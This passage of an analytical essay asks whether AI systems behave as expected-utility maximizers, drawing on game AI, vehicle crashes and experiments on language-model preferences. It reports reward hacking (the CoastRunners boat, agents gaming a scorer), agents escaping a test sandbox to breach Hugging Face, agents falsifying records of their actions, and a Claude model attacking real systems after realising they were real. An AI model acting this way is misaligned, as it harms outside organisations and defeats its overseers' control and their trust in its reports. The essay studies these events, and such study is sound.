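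The planner minimizes cost for one goal at a time. It doesn't estimate probabilities or trade goals off against each other. It also has some goals that no global maximizer would have. For example, "Death" is a goal with a priority of 100, compared with 8 for "Work", because the program has to plan how a character falls when the player shoots him.

Players attributed abilities to these soldiers that the program did not give them. Each soldier was just moving to the nearest safe cover, sometimes by a back route, which looked like flanking. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, and since more enemies always appeared later in the level, players assumed that he had summoned them, although the program had no mechanism for this. Khoo, Dunham and colleagues, in *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques*, note that players often credit game characters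 with more intelligence than they have. People watching a robot or a chatbot could easily make the same mistake.

### Utility in *The Sims*

*The Sims*, a simulation of household life from 2000, chooses actions with a formula that looks more like expected utility. Doornbos (1997), in *Jefferson TDR*, a design note from the studio Maxis, explains an early version. Each object in the house advertises how much it would raise a person's needs, such as food or fun. The program calculates the person's happiness, which is roughly the average of the needs, before and after each possible action. It then reduces the gain according to distance:

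score = gain in happiness / (attenuation × distance + 1)

The attenuation is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much distance matters for that action. Each need also has a cutoff above which further increases add nothing.

In an example with invented numbers, a woman has three needs, each with a cutoff of 80. Food is at 30, energy at 50 and fun at 74, and the attenuation is always 0.1.

| Action | Effect | Gain in happiness | Distance | Score |
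|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat from the fridge | Food rises to 72 | 42 / 3 = 14 | 10 | 14 / 2 = 7.0 |
| Nap on the sofa | Energy rises to 77 | 27 / 3 = 9 | 1 | 9 / 1.1 = 8.2 |
| Watch television | Fun rises to 94, counted as 80 | 6 / 3 = 2 | 2 | 2 / 1.2 = 1.7 |

A hungry game character takes a nap because the sofa is close, although eating would make her happier. When she wakes up, another nap could add only 1 point of happiness, so she goes to the fridge. The program scores only the next action, so it never compares "nap, then eat" with "eat, then nap".

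Sims don't plan ahead, according to David "Rez" Graham, the lead AI programmer of *The Sims 4*, in PC Gamer's *'Sims don't plan anything' says former Sims 4 developer*. For example, a sim won't go to bed early to have time for exercise before work. Developers tried to add planning to both *The Sims 3* and *The Sims 4*, and dropped it each time. Graham says the player would just be "watching a fish tank" if sims ran their own lives well. Players also would not understand why a sim was going to bed before it was tired.

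Doornbos called the quantity "happiness", but designers now usually call it "utility". A post on the publisher's forum, *Q&A with Alleged Lead AI Programmer for Sims 4*, describes a "utility system" that scores every suitable action and then picks at random among the best few, favoring higher scores, so by design it doesn't always take its best option. The post also says that sims wash dishes in the bathroom because the score depends mostly on distance and the bathroom sink may be nearer.

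*Utility systems*, a guide for game developers, warns that "utility" means something quite different in economics. Game designers often build a scoring formula with many parameters and adjust them until the characters seem to make good decisions. According to Dill's *Dual-Utility Reasoning*, scores have an advantage over yes-or-no rules because they can reflect small differences between situations. But the scores in *The Sims* contain no probabilities and measure how attractive an action should be right now. The game is weak evidence even that characters need to make good decisions. According to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk*, Maxis once replaced one of the game's systems with a random-number generator, and players were just as happy to make up stories about the results.

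### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays to win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games to learn from. It has three main parts:

- A neural network looks at a position and estimates two things: how likely each move is to be the right choice, and the expected result of the game, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1.
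- A tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, with 800 simulations for each move during training.
- Self-play produces the training data. After each game, the training process adjusts the network so that its expected results move closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities move closer to the share of simulations that the search gave each move.

The search corrects the network's first impressions, the network learns from the corrections, and the next search starts from a better network.

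The expected result is an expected utility. Suppose one move leads to a win 40% of the time and a draw 60%, while another leads to a win 60% of the time, a draw 10% and a loss 30%. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the first move is worth 0.4 and the second 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so AlphaZero favors the first, safer move. A program that counted only wins would choose the second.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation in this kind of search into four phases. The program selects a path through the positions it has already examined, adds a new position at the end, evaluates it with the network, and passes the result back up the path. To select a path, it repeatedly takes the move a from position s with the highest value of

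Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the earlier simulations that went through this move, and P is the network's probability for it. N(s, a) counts those simulations, and N(s) is the total for all moves from the position. The constant c controls how much the program explores. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly, and Q runs from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

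Suppose the program has already run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves, so √N(s) is 10:

| Move | Q | P | Simulations | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 80 | 7.5 / 81 = 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 15 | 3.75 / 16 = 0.23 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.25 / 6 = 0.21 | 0.51 |

Move A has the best average, but the program examines B next because it has tried B much less. If this simulation reaches a new position that the network values at 0.82, B's average rises to (15 × 0.50 + 0.82) / 16 = 0.52, and the program will examine B again. If the results stay this good, B will eventually overtake A. If they turn out badly, the program will return to A, because B's bonus shrinks with each visit. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move it examined most often. During training, it instead picks each move with probability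 proportional to those counts, which gives it more varied games to learn from.

On the opponent's turns, the search selects the moves that are best for the opponent. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that, with enough simulations, this kind of search converges on the result each side can guarantee against perfect play.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero's network directed its search toward the most promising positions.

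### How close AlphaZero comes to the ideal

AlphaZero computes expected utilities and acts on them, rather than only behaving as if it did. Its one objective is the result of the game, and it doesn't value a quick win above a slow one. Its planning covers the whole game because the network estimates the final result even when the search stops after a few moves. Apollo's planner, by contrast, considered only the next stretch of road.

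The calculation is still approximate. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. At 80,000 positions per second, AlphaZero would need roughly 10^42 seconds to look at them all. Its probabilities also come from games against itself, so they describe how a game between two copies of AlphaZero would end, even when its opponent is a different player.

AlphaZero differs most from a global maximizer in the scope of its objective. Its chess network has 4,672 outputs, each representing a way to move a piece from a particular square, and the program removes moves that are illegal in the current position. Its Go network has 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing. AlphaZero plays better when it can search for longer, so extra computers would raise its chance of winning, but none of its outputs could obtain them.

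AlphaZero also assigns no value, positive or negative, to being switched off. It predicts the future using a simulator of the game's rules, in which every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Its designers did not include shutdown in the simulator, so better planning with the same simulator would not change this.

Even within the game, the program doesn't always maximize its objective. In the matches, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%. If draws are impossible, playing on at that point has an expected value of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, while resigning is worth −1, so a strict maximizer would never resign. The resignation rule overrides the search to avoid playing out games that are almost certainly lost.

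Schrittwieser and colleagues' program MuZero learns its own model of a game from experience, so it doesn't need a simulator. The model has to predict only what matters for planning: points, good moves and the expected result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. In the Atari games, it values early points slightly more than late ones, multiplying a point's value by 0.997 for each decision of delay. Each decision lasts four frames, at 60 frames per second, so a point 15 seconds away counts about half as much as one now.

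When a program learns its model, designers have less control over what the model covers. If people often switched MuZero off during training, and its moves affected how often they did, it could learn to avoid shutdown, much as the delivery robot learned to avoid the technician. Nothing like this happens when MuZero trains on chess or the Atari games.

MuZero also played Atari games well when the researchers cut its search to a single simulation, so that it followed its network's first choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had learned the benefits of search during training, so it could play well without maximizing anything when it chose an action.

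### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it, and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Their program doesn't play Go well in general. It leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

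Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses: training KataGo on positions that contain the trick, training it against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against these versions, respectively. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

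KataGo's preferences are perfectly coherent, since it always ranks a win above a loss. But its estimates are wrong in positions that self-play rarely produced, and its search relies on those estimates. The attackers exploited KataGo by using information that KataGo lacked, not by using a money pump. Bales expected that even perfect adherence to the axioms would not prevent this kind of exploitation. These results show that a program can be superhuman on average and still approximate the ideal poorly when someone seeks out its worst positions.

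### The boat that never finished

A program can also pursue the wrong objective very well. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (2016), then at OpenAI, describe an agent they trained by reinforcement learning to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players usually try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward.

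The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. On average, it scored about 20% higher than human players.

The boat scored more points than people who raced properly. The problem was that scoring points was not the same as racing well, and the boat could exploit this difference without a wide-ranging goal or unusual actions, using only the controls that every player has. A local optimizer can therefore do something its designers strongly dislike. The agent acted only inside the lagoon, so the damage was limited to it.

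### General game agents

*Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy couldn't play Go. Newer agents use one language or vision model for many games.

Course slides from Stanford (2026) outline a simple game-playing agent built on a language model. The program gives the model a goal and prompts it for a plan. Then, until the game ends, the program repeatedly reads the state of the game, prompts the model to choose an action that suits the goal, the plan and the latest observation, and carries it out. A better version keeps a database of past experience and looks up relevant entries before planning and acting, so the agent can improve without retraining.

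Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, follows spoken or written instructions in 3D games. It is built around a Gemini model, sees the same screen as a human player and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. Earlier that year, another Gemini model finished the role-playing game *Pokémon Blue*. The first complete run took more than 800 hours, according to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5.

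These agents choose less like maximizers than AlphaZero does, because nothing in the Stanford loop calculates the expected result of each action. The language model may compare alternatives before it chooses, but the loop doesn't require it to.

Their scope, however, is closer to that of a global maximizer. The objective is now a sentence that a user can change, and it can refer to anything described in the model's training data. AlphaZero had no concept of a computer or an off switch, but a language model's training data describes both at length. The Stanford agent can still act only inside the game, because its loop sends every action there. But SIMA 2 uses a keyboard and mouse, which could also operate other software, as Tesla's digital Optimus does. It stays in the game only as long as its developers don't connect it to anything else.

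The planning horizon is harder to state than before. A written plan can cover the whole of *Pokémon Blue*, but the agent never estimates how each button press changes its chance of finishing the game. It can play for hundreds of hours by following its notes one step at a time.

AlphaZero's objective is part of its training and its search, so nothing that happens in a game can change it. The *Pokémon* agent's goals could change during play because it kept them in notes, along with a summary of its progress, and rewrote the notes as it went. According to Google's report, false statements about the game sometimes got into these notes and took a very long time to correct, and in the meantime the agent could fixate on impossible goals.

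## What accident and incident records show

Engineers can describe what they built into a machine, but they can't always predict what it will do. Accident investigators start from the behavior and look for its cause, so their reports are one place to look for evidence that a deployed system picked up a goal nobody intended.

### Factory robots

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in the federal census of workplace deaths, fewer than two a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. In 78% of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often while someone was doing maintenance on it.

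A death in 1984 had a similar pattern. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes how a robot that unloaded a die-casting machine trapped its operator between the back of the robot and a steel safety bar. He had worked in die casting for 15 years and taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

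A robot that replays saved positions makes the same movement whether or not someone is in the way, so these deaths can be explained without any goal beyond reaching the next position. That inference rests mainly on how such robots work, because a census of deaths doesn't record what the controller was computing.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, obtained the car's data and reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

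| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
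| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 meters away and traveling at 20 meters per second. Its software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared, with the braking force building up over 1.4 seconds. The car would have covered about 26 meters while the braking force built up and another 16 before it stopped, or 42 meters in total.

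By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to avoid her within those limits. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because false alarms might otherwise cause violent maneuvers. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had not provided for hard braking that could only make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, having slowed slightly only because its route turned right at the next intersection.

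The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and operator oversight. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving, without fully replacing them.

The car followed its route, but its software modeled the road incorrectly. Nothing in this sequence suggests an unintended goal. The car was also a poor maximizer of the goal it had. Any planner that gave weight to injuries would have braked hard in the last second, because a slower impact does less harm.

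### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. Fortune (2024) reports that the car ran over her and stopped, then pulled over while she was pinned beneath it, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car then lost track of where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.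 It classified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

Cruise's designers intended its cars to clear the road after minor collisions. The mistake was to act on a single classification as if it were certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking a lane counts as 1 unit of harm, dragging a person counts as 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that someone is under the car. Pulling over then has an expected harm of 100, while staying still has a harm of 1. A planner that did this calculation would have stayed still, provided that it still included the 1% chance. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles, telling the US road safety regulator NHTSA that a car might pull over when it should remain stationary.

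Both crashes count against the view that maximization is the main source of danger. In each case, a system that came closer to maximizing expected utility over the intended objective, with better estimates of what was on the road, would probably have caused less harm.

The Cruise case also involved concealment, but by people. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. According to Cruise's own summary, one reason was that at a meeting the morning after the crash, the company had not told officials about the dragging.

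### Waymo's freeway ban and crash rate

On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to get past a police car. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). At the end of November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

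Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it covers far more driving than any single investigation could.

The crash rate is consistent with the ban. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. An average over every kind of road can also hide a serious weakness on one kind. The DMV acted on the risk that a car in a work zone would eventually hit someone.

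The police incident looks the most like resistance to human control. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes the police car as a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. A car might try to pass it because it valued finishing its trip above obeying the police, or because it mistook the patrol vehicle for an ordinary slow driver. Engineers could distinguish these explanations by replaying the scene with a slow delivery van in place of the patrol car, then checking whether the software had recognized the police signal during the incident.

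Even a long record of driving can reveal little about wider ambitions, because a car can do so little about them. Suppose someone starts with a 10% suspicion that a driving network has learned to value staying in service for years. The network controls only steering and speed, so its crashes would look much the same either way. If the chance of seeing the actual record is 0.98 with the hidden objective and 0.99 without it, the suspicion should fall from 10% to

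(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 9.9%

The crash record has almost no bearing on the question. Records of systems with more possible actions could be much more informative.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Language-model agents, which run a language model in a loop with tools, have many more options than a self-driving car. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

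The test gave each agent software with a known flaw and asked it to exploit that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents in training began leaving one another messages through a shared internal service. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. In early July, the security team rebuilt the service after an outage, which happened to erase the messages. The people in charge did not yet know what the agents had been using the service for. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

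OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board by July 13, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

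OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident:

- Agents cheated on their tasks to earn a higher score.
- They kept going when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted goals from one another.

Training had encouraged some of this. During one training run for the main model, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often and were sometimes reinforced for it. The company compares the cheating to the *CoastRunners* boat that circled a lagoon for points instead of racing. Unlike the boat, which could only steer, these agents could write software, search the internet and recruit help.

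### What the agents were trying to achieve

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the goal as stealing test solutions. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

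If the agents had been pursuing only the assigned task, they would have looked for the intended flaw or reported that the task was impossible. Instead, most were reward-seeking, meaning they acted to score well with whatever was grading them, not to do what the grade was supposed to measure. This goal was not quite the assigned task, but it was not an independent ambition either. METR reports that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in quickly.

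Some of the agents' reasoning resembled expected utility maximization. One agent had prepared an experiment on the scorer that could have spoiled the agent's own result. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might do damage in more than 20%, so it didn't run it. The agent was roughly comparing probabilities and outcomes, with its own score as the utility.

By contrast, some other agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the group. This conflicts with the usual prediction from arguments about instrumental convergence, that an agent will protect itself so that it can finish its task. The sacrifice was sometimes small, since recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have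 had no reason to help.

The prediction that agents will gather resources fits the records better. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the collective. They didn't need a lasting goal about the world to do this, because these resources also help with cheating on a test.

The group did not behave like a single maximizer. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One had decided not to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

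The questions used for robots and cars have an unusual combination of answers for these agents. Their objective, a score on a test, was about as narrow as AlphaZero's, but their actions included almost anything that software can do over a network. The effort also outlasted individual agents. The one that started the message board passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget. None of the published evidence suggests that the agents had an objective about the wider world that would have continued after the test.

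Some direct evidence suggests that the behavior depended on circumstances. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. An agent with a fixed goal should be less sensitive to such changes, although an agent that behaves well only when it expects supervision could produce the same result.

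Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher who took part in the investigation, writes that the agents seldom seemed motivated to mislead humans either. They did try to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained false entries, but they were trying to fool the scorer. That motive is only somewhat reassuring, because the investigators had to read the same records.

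### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the models connected to the internet.

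The models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the systems were real, and it carried on each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, where 15 real systems ran it. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
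- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic says it found no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own", which is the natural reading of most of what happened. The models were looking for a flag, as instructed. Like the Uber and Cruise cars, they mostly held false beliefs, in their case about where they were. Opus 4.7 is the exception, because it continued after correcting its belief. It was still pursuing the assigned task, but past any limit the testers would have accepted.

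A narrow task also led Mythos 5 to seek money. The model needed an account to publish its software, and the account required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a free email provider instead. It sought money only to complete its task, just as the delivery robot resisted shutdown only to deliver the parcel.

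The absence of independent goals in six runs is weak evidence about such models in general. Even if the runs were a random sample of similar incidents and reviewers would always recognize an independent goal, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in six runs if 39% of such incidents involved one (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). Six runs without one therefore can't rule out rates as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level.

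Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three different situations. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that unauthorized communication increased over the course of training, and that agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to find the message board and use it. When earlier models cheated, they mostly took simple shortcuts, such as looking up answers on public websites. Someone who had studied only those cases would not have predicted a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents.

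### Who writes the record

The organizations involved wrote, paid for or set limits on much of this evidence. The NTSB's Tempe report is the most independent, since Congress requires the agency to investigate accidents and its reports can't serve as evidence in lawsuits for damages. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman (2024), who analyzed the crash using the published reports, describes the technical half as redacted.

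METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, but it worked within agreed limits. OpenAI chose the dates in question and could remove non-public information. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They had no access to the main model, so they couldn't test how it behaved in other circumstances. They also agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. Those two questions matter most for deciding whether the agents had wider goals.

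Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. The first two organizations Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic found them only because it went looking, up to three months after they happened. OpenAI has since disclosed further incidents at outside testers, one of which also involved a misconfigured environment.

In October 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The requests concern security, outside evaluation and monitoring, so the answers may reveal more about the companies' controls than about what the agents were trying to do. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that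 lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. By early December, the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

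## Experiments on the consistency of language-model agents

In an experiment, researchers can give a language model the same decision hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, to check whether its choices fit a single objective. Incidents don't allow this because each happens only once, in circumstances nobody chose.

### How an agent is assembled

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To turn it into an agent, developers add an ordinary program, often called a scaffold, that runs a loop:

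1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to run some code or open a web page.
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

The software that runs a language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, therefore treat an agent as a combination of model, scaffold, sampling method and tools. They ran seven models 300 times at each of several temperatures in a simulated trading job that tempts the agent to use inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature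 zero and 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused to break them at every temperature.

The five questions have less definite answers for these agents than for cars or game programs. An agent's objective comes from the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the tendencies the model acquired in training. Nothing in the loop combines these into one score. As with the general game agents, the objective can cover anything words can describe, and there is no fixed planning horizon. The available actions depend on the tools, so the same model might be able to do arithmetic in one product and spend money in another.

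The assigned task persists only as long as the scaffold keeps it in the record, but any lasting preference the model acquired in training would be present in every run, whatever the task. Some experiments look for such preferences by asking a model to choose between states of the world.

Other experiments measure how consistent a model's mistakes are. Researchers have also called this "coherence", but it is different from preference coherence, which is how well an agent's choices fit the axioms. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that varies between repeated attempts at the same task. The fruit trader who traded in a circle had incoherent preferences but would make the same trades every time, while a chess program could always rank winning above drawing and drawing above losing and still blunder at random.

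### Fitting utilities to choices

The best-known study of models' preferences is *Utility Engineering*, from the Center for AI Safety and two universities. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair ten times in each order, because models sometimes pick whichever option comes first.

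There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked each model about roughly 9,000 of them, concentrating on pairs that looked close. They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fall in poverty has an average utility of 0.8, the kayak has 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference is 0.6 and the square root is also 0.6, so the model should choose the fall in poverty with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

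A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred option in 92.0% of pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit tended to be better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses settled all three comparisons.

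This is better evidence than a utility function for a bottle cap, which can be fitted to any behavior after the fact, because the fitted function predicts choices that were not used to fit it. But a good fit shows only that the model ranks outcomes consistently. Expected utility theory also requires the model to value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. *Utility Engineering* therefore included lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" among the options. If $100 has a utility of 0.6 and $0 has −0.2, this lottery should have a utility of 0.2. Models with higher MMLU scores came closer to the correct value, with a correlation of −0.87 between score and error. The paper reports a weaker version of the same pattern when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, for example by comparing a party's victory in an election with victories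 by its individual candidates.

The researchers also looked for signs that models value some situations as a means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to the values implied by the probabilities of each ending. The effect disappeared when they replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

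Researchers trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on a model with 1 billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The larger model's internal activity therefore contains information about how it ranks outcomes, though a probe can't establish that the model uses that information to choose.

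The rankings included preferences that developers probably didn't intend. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but also more opposed to gaining power by force. The researchers say these answers don't indicate that the models actively resist being changed.

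GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fit poorly with the idea of a single lasting objective. When the researchers offered it $1,000 now or a larger sum later, it discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose an agent values a dollar that is t months away at 1 / (1 + 0.1t) dollars today. It would take $1,000 now over $1,500 in a year, which is worth only $1,500 / 2.2 = $682 to it today. But if both payments were five years further off, they would be worth $1,000 / 7 = $143 and $1,500 / 8.2 = $183, so the agent would plan to wait for the larger one. Five years later, it would change its mind and take the $1,000. The researchers emphasize that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future, but an agent that discounts this way can't be relied on to carry out its own long-term plans.

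### Strengthening one option

Each of these tests uses a fixed set of outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked whether a model's preferences extend to new outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

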